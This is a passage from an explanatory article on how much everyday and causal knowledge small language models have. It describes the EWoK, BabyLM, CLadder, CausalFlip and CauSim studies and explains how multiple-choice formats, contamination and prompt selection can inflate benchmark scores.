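| Physical interactions | A dropped object moves toward the ground | 67 | 76 | 91 |
| Material properties | An object that people can see through is transparent | 67 | 76 | 92 |
| Physical relations | The object that takes up more space is bigger | 63 | 72 | 89 |
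| Spatial relations | If A is left of B, then B is right of A | 62 | 75 | 96 |

Models did best on social matters and worst on space and size. These differences remained after Ivanova and colleagues accounted for sentence length, word frequency and the design of the items. People write a great deal about friends, enemies and bosses but seldom mention what they can see for themselves, which may partly explain the differences.

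Scores near 75% overstate how many items a model understands. If a model knows a share k of the items and gets half of the rest right, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Llama 3 8B, which scored 75%, would then know about half of the items.

Model size mattered less here than it does for recalling obscure facts. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5B parameters, scored 66%, and Mistral 7B scored 78%, the same as Llama 3 70B. Training text seems to matter a lot for small models. Microsoft's phi-1 and phi-1.5 both have 1.3B parameters, but phi-1, a programming model, scored 52% and phi-1.5 scored 73%.

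Some correct answers also depended on details that should be irrelevant. Phi-2, a model with 2.7B parameters, scored between 70% and 77% on the five versions of the test, which differed only in their names, objects and places. People's scores varied by less than 2 points. Models also tended to do well on the items that a crude word-matching method got right. That method ignores word order and scored only 39% overall, so word associations alone cannot explain the models' results, but they probably helped.

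The human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Many participants wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone would be south of them after they turned around. On physical dynamics, the best model beat the human average by 9 points.

### Asking the model directly

A more natural test is to ask the model whether a scenario makes sense. Ivanova and colleagues asked models to rate each combination of context and target from 1 to 5 and, separately, to choose which of the two contexts suited a target better. They gave each model two worked examples and limited its reply to the permitted numbers.

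Nearly every model scored lower on ratings than on probabilities, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Many models gave the same rating to everything. MPT-7B got 73% on probabilities, but it rated the right combination strictly above the wrong one only 2% of the time. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 78% and 40%. The usual scoring hides this failure because it gives half credit when both ratings are equal.

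People gave almost the same judgments whether they rated scenarios or chose between contexts. A small model must also understand the instructions and use a rating scale, and it may fail at these even when it assigns the right sentence a higher probability. Probability scores therefore better measure what a small model has learned from text, though direct questions are closer to what a user will get from it. Most of the 20 models had no training in following instructions, and all date from 2024 or earlier, so today's small chat models may show a narrower gap.

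### Models that read about as much as a child hears

According to *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026), Eldan and Li showed in *TinyStories* (2023) that models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write coherent English after training on a restricted set of synthetic stories. But a coherent story is weak evidence of everyday knowledge, because the model can keep to situations that appear often in its training stories, whereas an EWoK item sets the situation in advance.

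The BabyLM challenge allows a direct comparison, because the models entered are tested on both BLiMP and EWoK. The organisers limit training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and models may train on it about ten times (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The official text includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and Simple English Wikipedia.

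BabyLM models learn grammar well from this much text. After the first round, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) attributed the models' near-human BLiMP scores to genuine grammatical generalisation. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some third-round entries matched a 70B Llama model on BLiMP.

BabyLM models score much lower on EWoK than on BLiMP. The best model in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) scored 86.1% on BLiMP and 58.4% on EWoK. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) gives the standings for the 2026 round as of September. The paper's own 304-million-parameter model had the highest EWoK score of the 55 entries in the 100-million-word track, at 59.5%. The table compares it with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline and four smaller models that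 Vaira and colleagues trained outside the competition.

| Parameters | Training text | BLiMP | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 million | 10 million words of the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 64.7 | 49.8 |
| 58 million | 37 million words of *Britannica* | 66.0 | 50.4 |
| 58 million | 10 million words of BabyLM text | 71.8 | 50.1 |
| 58 million | 37 million words of BabyLM text | 76.3 | 51.2 |
| 98 million (GPT-2 baseline) | 100 million words of BabyLM text | 74.7 | 54.4 |
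| 304 million | 100 million words of BabyLM text | 79.5 | 59.5 |

Random guessing would score 50% on both tests. The leading entry in September had covered 59% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on grammar, and 19% on everyday knowledge. The 58-million-parameter model with the best grammar had covered 53% on grammar and 2% on everyday knowledge. Differences of one point on EWoK mean little, since Brasoveanu and colleagues saw scores vary by 1.4 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

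The *Britannica* models did no better on EWoK. Encyclopaedias are written for readers who already have everyday knowledge, such as what happens to a dropped cup. More parameters didn't help either. Vaira and colleagues trained models of 360 million to 705 million parameters on the same 10 million words of *Britannica*, and these scored 50% to 51%. At this scale, the limit seems to be the amount and kind of text rather than the models' capacity to store what it contains.

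A low EWoK score can have causes other than missing knowledge. The model has to combine two sentences, so it may know what "left" means but fail to apply it to Ali and the piano. Some items mainly test vocabulary, such as knowing that an object you can see through is called transparent. But BabyLM models also do poorly on COMPS, which uses minimal pairs to test knowledge of things' properties. The six models in the table scored 51% to 59% on it, so EWoK's two-part format cannot be the whole explanation.

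*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes several attempts to raise a French model's score on a French translation of EWoK. The model had 125 million parameters and 100 million words of training text. The researchers tried extra Wikipedia text chosen to suit EWoK, dictionary definitions, and relevant text in the prompt, but the score stayed between 49.9% and 51.0%. Random guessing on the 2,200 items would score between 47.9% and 52.1% in 95% of cases, so there was no sign of knowledge. Relevant text in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the model also had trouble using what it was given, although faults in the translation could have contributed.

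### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Small models pick up some everyday knowledge, and the best evidence comes from sentences about single events. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2023), cited by Ivanova and colleagues, Kauf and colleagues compared sentences that swap who does what to whom. Models strongly favoured possible events over impossible ones, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" over "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

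This result rules out the view that these models learn only grammar, since "The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatical. But a model needs only a broad pattern to reject that sentence. Buyers are nearly always people or organisations, and training text repeats this with thousands of different buyers. Mahowald and colleagues count knowing which words can fill which slots in a sentence as part of formal competence, so some of this success may count as knowledge of language under their distinction. The nanny and the boy are both people, so choosing between them requires knowing what nannies usually do. A small model can therefore avoid absurd sentences and still be a poor judge of what is likely, and readers will find errors of the second kind harder to notice.

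### What a higher probability means

A model can give a sentence a high probability for reasons unrelated to its truth. The French model scored 34% on a translated grammar test, well below chance, because the translation had put rarer words in the correct sentences. In one group of items, the right answer to a question about who was kissed contained the word for "doctor" and the wrong answer contained the word for "chair". The model gave the answer with "chair" a higher probability, apparently because that word was more common in its training text. A true sentence can also have a low probability when there are many ways to state the same fact, because the model divides its probability among them.

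Scoring methods can even make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that models with no training at all scored about 42% on a five-option test of keeping track of objects, where chance is 20%. This happened because the scoring method interacted with the length and word frequency of the options. Running an untrained model through a test first is an easy way to catch this problem.

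In a well-controlled design such as EWoK, a score clearly above chance shows that the model's predictions depend on the situation a text describes. It doesn't show that the model would state the fact when asked, as MPT-7B's ratings show, or that it would apply the fact in longer writing. The comparison also covers only the sentences the researchers supply. A model may rank "The piano is right of Ali" above the alternative but assign a higher probability to a third, false sentence when it writes freely.

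## Causal questions when the familiar words are removed

A model that has read many times that smoking causes cancer can answer a question about smoking correctly without any causal inference. To see how much its answers depend on such stored facts, researchers replace the familiar words in the question with "X1" and "X2", or with made-up words. The structure and the numbers stay the same, so a model that infers its answers from them should do equally well.

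### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) summarises. At the first level, someone observes one thing and asks how likely another is. At the second, they ask what an action would bring about. At the third, they ask what would have happened in a known case if something had been different.

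Suppose half of a population carries a gene that makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. Smokers make up 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. The table gives invented cancer rates for each group.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 20% | 10% |
| Non-carriers | 12% | 2% |

In this population, 80% of smokers are carriers, so someone who only observes it sees cancer in 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 12% = 18.4% of smokers. Only 20% of non-smokers are carriers, so their rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The difference is 14.8 percentage points, but the gene accounts for part of it.

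An intervention changes who smokes without changing who has the gene. If everyone smoked, half of the smokers would be carriers, and 16% would get cancer (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 12%). If nobody smoked, 6% would (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%). Smoking therefore adds 10 percentage points, not 14.8. Elazar and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to estimate the effect of word counts.

The third level concerns people whose outcome is already known. Among 1,000 smokers, 160 of the 800 carriers and 24 of the 200 non-carriers have cancer, 184 in total. If none of the 1,000 had smoked, 80 carriers and 4 non-carriers would have it, 84 in total. Assuming that smoking never prevents a cancer, 100 of the 184 patients, or 54%, would have stayed free of it if they had not smoked. Nobody can check this for a single patient, so such questions need stronger assumptions than those at the other two levels.

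If a test only asks whether smoking raises the risk of cancer, all of these calculations give the answer "yes". A model would pass even if it ignored the gene, or ignored the numbers and relied on what it had read about smoking.

### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models recite causal facts rather than reason about causes. People have written down many causal facts, and a model can learn from patterns in them which causal statement fits which question, without representing the system the statement describes. They conjecture that models do this whenever they appear to succeed at causal inference. They also found that the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

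The argument is compatible with a model having causal knowledge in the sense used here, since a model that recites "smoking causes cancer" is right and can be useful. It implies that a model will fail when the text contains no fact to recite, or when the stated situation contradicts the usual facts.

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2022) had earlier tested a simple case of such a contradiction in *Counterfactual reasoning*. They gave five models a passage that began "If cats had liked vegetables" and compared the probabilities of "carrots" and "fish" as the food that families would give their cats. GPT-3, the largest of the five, gave "carrots" the higher probability in 71% of such items. In another version, the second sentence began "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. The share of items favoring "carrots" fell to 28% for GPT-3, but only from 61% to 57% for RoBERTa and from 54% to 52%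 for GPT-2. The smaller models seemed to respond mainly to the word "vegetables", whatever the passage said about it.

### CLadder

Much of the later work uses CLadder, a test that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It has about 10,000 yes/no questions at all three levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how software generates the questions. The software starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, computes the right answer from the graph and a set of probabilities, and then turns the problem into English with sentence templates. One question, for example, gives the chance that an alarm rings as 66% for people who drink coffee and 42% for people who don't, and asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring.

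On CLadder, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4 scored 62% and the first LLaMA model scored 44%. GPT-4 may have done better because it was better at causal inference or because it knew more about smoking, vaccines and coffee. Yu and Zhou (2026) set out to separate these explanations in *Caliper*.

### Replacing the names with X1 and X2

Yu and Zhou took 1,500 CLadder questions with everyday variable names, 500 at each level, and replaced the names with placeholders. "Smoking" became X1 and "cancer" became X2, while the numbers, the causal graph and the right answer stayed the same. They gave both versions to five models with 3.8B to 14B parameters. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

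| Level | Everyday names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Intervening | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| What would have happened | 56.0 | 53.4 |

All five models lost between 6.2 and 9.8 points of accuracy on intervention questions. Nine larger models, with 70B to about 1,000B parameters, lost nearly as much, 6.7 points on average. Only one of them, the 405B Hermes 3, did not lose accuracy.

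Yu and Zhou argue that the drop reflects the loss of familiar words, because nothing else in the problem changed. One of their examples shows how familiar words can produce a right answer without inference. The question describes patients who either were or were not assigned a drug. Low cholesterol is 5 points more common in the assigned group (76% against 71%), and having a sister is 40 points less common (8% against 48%). The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. If the assignment affects cholesterol only through sisters, the effect of having a sister is

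(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

so the right answer is no. The 14B model Qwen2.5 said no with 99% confidence. But everyday knowledge gives the same answer with no calculation, since sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol. With placeholders, the model switched to yes with 55% confidence, which is close to a coin toss.

The example also shows a flaw in the method. The software treated "having" as the name to replace, so the new question contained the phrase "X3 a sister". The coffee question became one about whether "X2 coffee" would make X1 more likely to ring. These replacements damage the grammar and leave some familiar words in place. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the problem but think it is too small to explain the overall pattern.

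### Scores with no room to fall

The models scored 50.8% on observational questions with everyday names, which is no better than guessing. Placeholders could not have lowered that score by much even if they had made the questions unreadable. The flat result on these questions therefore does little to support the conclusion Yu and Zhou draw from it, that placeholders do not simply make every question harder.

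The same problem affects the comparison between types of intervention question. Accuracy fell most, from 72.0% to 61.3%, on questions about whether one thing raises the chance of another. Yu and Zhou point out that these are the closest to sentences a model could have memorised, such as "smoking causes cancer". They are also the only intervention questions on which the small models started well above chance; on questions about which other variables to account for, the models started at 53.1%.

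Accuracy fell most on vaccine questions, by 21.3 points, and fell by 12.1 points on smoking questions, but rose by 8.8 points on questions about water. This fits the idea that models rely on well-known causal facts, though not perfectly, because accuracy fell more on questions about candles and penguins (18.5 points each) than on those about smoking. There were also few questions per topic, since 500 were spread over so many, and results differed widely among the five models.

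CLadder includes questions that already use made-up words, and on these the placeholders made no difference, with an average change of 0.04 points. Yu and Zhou treat this as a check that could have disproved their account. Here too, however, the scores had little room to fall. Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every intervention question, Mistral 7B answered yes to 92% of them, and the other three models scored near chance. The low scores are more informative than the missing drop because they show that the small models also fail when made-up words appear in ordinary sentences, so damaged grammar can't be the only cause of the failures with placeholders.

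### Everyday questions without their nouns

The losses were much larger on two tests of everyday causal reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE. Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in these questions. The small models' scores, excluding a 7B model that gave the same answer every time, fell from 74.8% to 47.8% on CRASS and from 68.3% to 57.2% on e-CARE. The larger models' scores fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

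These results provide little evidence about causal inference, because replacing the nouns removes information needed to answer the questions. For example, a question about whether a cup would have broken if it had landed on a pillow instead of concrete becomes one about whether an X1 would have broken if it had landed on an X2 instead of X3, which nobody could answer. CLadder questions state the numbers they depend on, whereas everyday questions require the reader to know facts about things like cups and pillows. On e-CARE, the share of right answers that turned wrong rose from 21% when the software replaced at most two nouns to 37% when it replaced eight or more, as one would expect if each replacement removed some of the necessary information.

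The drop on CLadder's intervention questions is therefore the best evidence among Yu and Zhou's results. It suggests that small models' causal knowledge is tied to particular words and that the models have little ability to work out an effect from a stated structure. The knowledge is real, because familiar names could not have raised the scores unless the models had learned something true about the things named. But it helps only when the right answer agrees with what people usually write.

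### Answers that depend on comparing two numbers

Some of the accuracy that remains with placeholders may not come from causal inference either. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) studied the program that generates CLadder's questions. They found that anyone can answer nearly all the questions about whether X raises the chance of Y, almost regardless of the graph, by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In another type of question, the wording alone determines the answer, because the answer to "does X affect Y" is always no and the answer to "does X not affect Y" is always yes.

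Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions of ten types and tested three models of 3B to 8B parameters on them. The models scored between 52% and 56% overall. They did best on questions about whether X raises the chance of Y, where they scored between 80% and 88%. None scored above 66% on any of the other nine types.

Replacing the names doesn't block this shortcut, because the model can still compare the two numbers. In Yu and Zhou's data, Qwen2.5-14B's score on these questions fell only from 77.9% to 74.8%. The model may have reasoned soundly in cases where comparing the numbers is the right method, or it may have compared them regardless of the graph. To distinguish these possibilities, a test needs many cases where the comparison gives the wrong answer.

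### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents a test in which similar wording should mislead a model. Each pair of questions is about the same three events. In one pair, the first question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The second asks whether the monsoon season will cause both, and the answer is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test.

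Other pairs keep the same templates but reverse the answers. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during "city budget week", but city budget week does not cause both the practice and the speed. A model therefore can't succeed by always answering yes to one template.

Wang and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model in three ways. They trained one version only on questions and answers, and another also on written reasoning steps, such as a statement that no causal path leads from the first event to the second. For the third version, they gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the steps, starting with the earliest words, so that it would do more of the reasoning internally. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of 1,000 questions. In the standard cases, one event causes two others (common cause), each event causes the next (chain), or two events cause a third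 (common effect).

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning steps | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Steps gradually removed | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

The model learned almost nothing from training on answers alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reliance on surface similarity, but a score of 52% looks more like guessing. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would choose the opposite of the right answer nearly every time and score close to zero.

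The gains from written steps are large, but they may not come from analysing causal structure. The test questions do not state what causes what, so answering them requires knowing or recognising it. The steps also describe the causal links among the same three events that later appear in the test. And in pairs like the one about typing, a model could learn to pick out city budget week as irrelevant using only a loose association between words.

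Wang and colleagues also put a block of irrelevant text before the reasoning steps in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full steps and 9.2 points for the one trained with the steps gradually removed. The causal relations had not changed, so both models must have depended partly on the form of the text.

### People are also swayed by the wording

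If sensitivity to irrelevant words proves that a system does not reason, the same standard should apply to people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios modelled on the EWoK test. People chose the right ending only 71% of the time, and their errors depended on details that should not matter.

In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the scenario used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. People were also more accurate at judging whether a city was north or south of someone who had turned around than at judging the same for a painting. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, which suggests the mistakes were not just lapses of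 attention.

Many of the scenarios that were hard for people were also hard for models. Gemma 4 12B, the laptop-sized model, scored 61%, and its results across scenario types correlated closely with people's (0.89). To see why, Studdiford and Lupyan examined its attention heads, components that pass information between words. Some responded mainly to the relation in a sentence, such as "north of", and others to the objects, such as "painting". Switching off the object heads reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the relation heads did, and it also lowered accuracy more.

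This is a good reply to anyone who infers from content-driven errors alone that models cannot reason. It is less useful as a defence of small models' answers to CLadder. The people in this study judged everyday scenes and did not calculate the effect of an intervention from stated probabilities. Some of their errors may be sensible readings of a story, since a person who turns on the stove when there is stew in the room probably means to heat the stew. People can also notice and correct their mistakes when they stop to think, as Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge.

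The best models in the study made fewer errors than people did and resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. So although small models and people make similar errors, those errors do not limit what language models in general can do.

### Models that think before answering

For their main results, Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, so the models had no chance to work through the question. The question about sisters and cholesterol requires two subtractions and a division, which is hard for a model that must answer at once. Thinking helps models recall facts, and it should help at least as much with a calculation.

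Asking the small models to write out their reasoning did not reliably help. With one set of instructions that Yu and Zhou tried, 48% of answers had no usable yes or no, though a 256-token limit may have cut many replies short. Another set reduced the average accuracy loss from placeholders to 3.8 points, mainly because accuracy on the original questions fell. Showing models five sample questions with answers worked best. It raised Qwen2.5-14B to 72.2% on the placeholder version, above its 64.0% on the original questions without samples.

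DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model trained to reason, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss for the other large models. About a fifth of its answers were unusable, so the comparison is rough.

GPT-5.5 gave the clearest result for thinking. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, it scored 81.4% on their CLadder questions without thinking and 94.7% with it. With thinking, it also scored 94.1% on questions with nonsense words and 95.2% on questions whose causal links contradict common sense. A model that depended on familiar facts should have done badly on both kinds of question. These scores do not fit the version of the parrots argument in which models can only recite causal facts.

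Clarke and colleagues doubt that the model's CLadder scores show causal inference, because it may have learned the test's shortcuts from copies on the web. A random forest, a simple statistical method, scored 87% using features such as the first two numbers and the word "increase". When the researchers removed the background conditions and the description of the graph, five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. When they removed numbers that the answer depends on, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, which uses abstract names, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with thinking.

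The CounterBench score is hard to interpret. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, reached 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench's questions have exploitable patterns too. A model this strong may have scored at chance because the prompt asked for a one-word answer or because the test has faults. But the missing-numbers result is difficult to dismiss, because a model that was only calculating could not beat chance on questions that no longer contain enough information to answer.

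### Training small models on causal problems

Small models can learn CLadder quickly. Clarke and colleagues trained four models of 3B to 32B parameters on its questions, and all four exceeded 94% with 16,000 examples. The models improved at about the same rate, which suggests they were learning simple patterns that don't require a large model. Versions trained on 4,000 examples scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, better than before but below the random forest.

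A harder test requires a number as well as a yes or no. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) generated problems from random causal graphs with ten variables. Some used realistic names and links, some used real words with scrambled links, and some used random four-letter strings. The model had to calculate an effect to four decimal places. They took models already trained to reason and trained them further, first on worked solutions and then by rewarding correct final answers on 3,500 questions. They built the training data with the same method as CaLM, an existing test. The table gives accuracy on CaLM in percent.

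| Size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 15.4 | 58.5 |
| 8B | 21.3 | 86.1 |
| 14B | 27.2 | 93.5 |
| 32B | 29.6 | 91.6 |

OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model, scored 55.4% without this training. The 14B model also scored 86.5% on questions that required adjusting for a common cause, like the gene in the smoking example. When Chen and colleagues left out two necessary facts, it detected the problem 86.5% of the time.

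An answer to four decimal places is much harder to guess than a yes or no, so these models must have learned to choose and carry out calculations. The comparison with o3 is less convincing, because the trained models also learned the test's own conventions. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a high "appearance" is 43.6% when traffic congestion is low and 5.1% when it is high. The question is whether high congestion would have made a high appearance more likely. Going by these figures, it would have made one less likely, but the expected answer is yes. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the trained 14B model 90%. On another type, the first round of training on worked solutions alone raised the 14B model from 1.4% to 78.8%, which looks more like learning the test's conventions than learning to reason.

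Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) provide a cleaner test of inference in *CauSim*. They used language models to write small programs that simulate causal systems, with meaningless four-letter strings as variable names. Running a program with one variable fixed gives the correct result of intervening on that variable. They trained a 3B Qwen model on systems that grew from two variables to eight, using only its own correct solutions as training examples. The model scored a point on the test only if it gave the correct value of every variable in the system.

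The table gives accuracy in percent on new systems with up to ten variables.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

Stored facts can't explain the gain on systems with meaningless names. The improvement carried over to medical systems, which the model had not seen in training, and to descriptions in plain English. Training on programs helped more with English descriptions than training on English descriptions did, and combining the two worked best. This is real but limited progress in causal inference. The trained model still failed on about 60% of the systems with meaningless names, and a newer 4B model without this training did better on medical systems.

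These results show that small models can learn causal inference with such training, but they don't apply to ordinary small models without it. A user can expect an ordinary small model to know many common causal facts. But if the user gives it a new set of causes and probabilities and asks what an intervention would do, it may answer just as fluently by comparing two numbers or repeating what people usually write.

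## How test formats overstate what small models know

Clarke and colleagues found that anyone could answer many CLadder questions by comparing two numbers. The multiple-choice exams that developers use to advertise their models also have shortcuts, so a model's score can rise without it storing any more facts. The best-known exam, MMLU, gives four options per question, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gives ten.

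### Answering with the question hidden

Suppose an exam asks where Oasis played their first concert and offers the Boardwalk in Manchester and three clubs in London. A model that has never encountered Oasis could still pick the Boardwalk because it is the odd one out. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) looked for such clues by giving four models the options without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorised test items alone did not seem to explain this, and the models could sometimes work out the missing question from the options.

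Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to find the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on options it had not seen. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Test | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50 | 83 |

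MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU to make guesses less likely to be right, but the trained model did slightly better on it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written wrong options make the right answer easier to spot.

These figures show how many questions a model could get right without reading them, not how many it normally gets right that way. Without the special training, the same 4B model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 models on 820 questions chosen to expose this shortcut, and found no reliance on it when the models could see the question. The shortcut therefore probably adds much less to an ordinary score than the table suggests. However, those questions tested common sense. On a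 factual exam, a small model has to guess more often than a large one, so clues in the options could help it more.

### The order of the options

A model may also favour one position in the list, and Chandak and colleagues note that the order of the options can affect results. In an extreme case, a model might know 20% of the answers and pick option A for the rest. If the right answers were spread evenly over four positions, it would score 20% + 80% × 0.25 = 40%. It would score 100% if they were all in position A and 20% if none were. Small models do have habits like this. For example, one 7B model in Yu and Zhou's tests answered no to every question about interventions.

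One remedy is to ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and to count only the questions that the model gets right every time. The model in the example would then score 20%, the share of questions whose answers it knows. Another remedy is to score each option separately. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) does this and divides the credit equally when options tie for the best score, so the position of the right answer doesn't affect the result.

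### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, can also raise its score. If a model would normally get 40% right but has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, it scores 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%.

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe how Microsoft tried to rule out the possibility that Phi-4, a 14B model, had seen test questions in training. They removed training text that overlapped with the tests, a step they call crucial because tests such as MMLU often take their questions from the web. They also gave the model the American AMC maths contests of November 2024, held after all the training data had been collected. Phi-4 outscored models of its own size and much larger ones. This is good evidence that its skill in maths is real, but it doesn't show whether the model had seen MMLU's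 factual questions.

Tests without answer options can also leak into training data. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes how the research group runs a test of short factual questions, says the group suspects contamination in one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

Faulty answer keys offer a partial check for memorisation. *From Small to Large* (2026) identifies 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study missed. On one of them, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer was to check the pulse. A model that had memorised this question with its key would have given the keyed answer, so the miss suggests that none of them had memorised it. However, no clinician has confirmed that the key is wrong.

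### Subtracting chance

With four options instead of EWoK's two, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If a small model scores 40% and knows a share k of the answers, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 40%, which gives

k = (40 − 25) / 75 = 20%

A model that knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest will get about 20 more right by luck, for a score of 40%. Correcting for guessing lowers the score to 20%, but developers usually publish the uncorrected figure. The correction matters most for weak models. Phi-4's score of 84.8% on MMLU falls only to 79.7%. Phi-4 therefore seems to know about twice as much as the model in the example before the correction, and about four times as much after it.

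Assuming that a model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer can overstate its knowledge, because it can often do better than chance. In the medical test, a rule that picked whichever option had most often been right in training, without using the question, scored 28%. Using 28% as the floor reduces the estimate of what the small model knows from 20% to 17%. Using the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' trained model got on MMLU would reduce it to less than 2%, but that is too harsh for a model without such training. A model with partial knowledge, which can always rule out two options but never choose between the other two, scores 50%, and the formula counts it as knowing a third of the answers.

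The correction for guessing also magnifies random error. On a 100-question exam, a score of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. Dividing by 0.75 widens that margin to about 13 points around the corrected score of 20%, so the model might know anywhere from 7% to 33% of the answers.

### The best of several prompts

Scores depend on how a tester words the prompt and reads the reply. Abdin and colleagues measured Llama 3.3 70B at 66.3% on MATH, a set of contest problems, and 78.9% on HumanEval, a coding test. Meta, its developer, had reported 77% and 88%. Abdin and colleagues suggest that Llama had particular trouble with their strict answer format.

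A tester who tries several prompts and publishes the best result will tend to overstate what a model can do, even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 40% and its results vary randomly between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score from five prompts will average 42.3%, and the best from twenty will average 43.7%.

A badly worded prompt can hide a fact the model has learned, so it is reasonable to try several. The tester needs to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report the score on another. It also helps to test competing models in the same way. *IronLLM* (2026) ran its 0.6B model and the competing models through the same software, with the same prompts where possible.

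### The same models with and without options

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with one indisputable answer and no options to choose from. The answers are mostly names, dates and numbers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar test that avoids yes/no questions because a model can guess the answers. Such tests measure stored facts only if the model can't look anything up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which introduces a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reports that models with tools get nearly everything right.

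Abdin and colleagues gave SimpleQA and both multiple-choice exams to the same models with the same software. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Model | Size | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 14B | 77.9 | 51.3 | 7.6 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 84.8 | 70.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 79.9 | 63.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 85.3 | 69.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 86.3 | 64.4 | 20.9 |
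| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 88.1 | 73.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 came within 1.5 points of Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and beat it by 6 points on MMLU-Pro, yet Llama scored seven times as high on SimpleQA. Every model scores lower on SimpleQA than on MMLU because it covers more obscure facts. But that can't explain the differences between models, because they all got the same questions.

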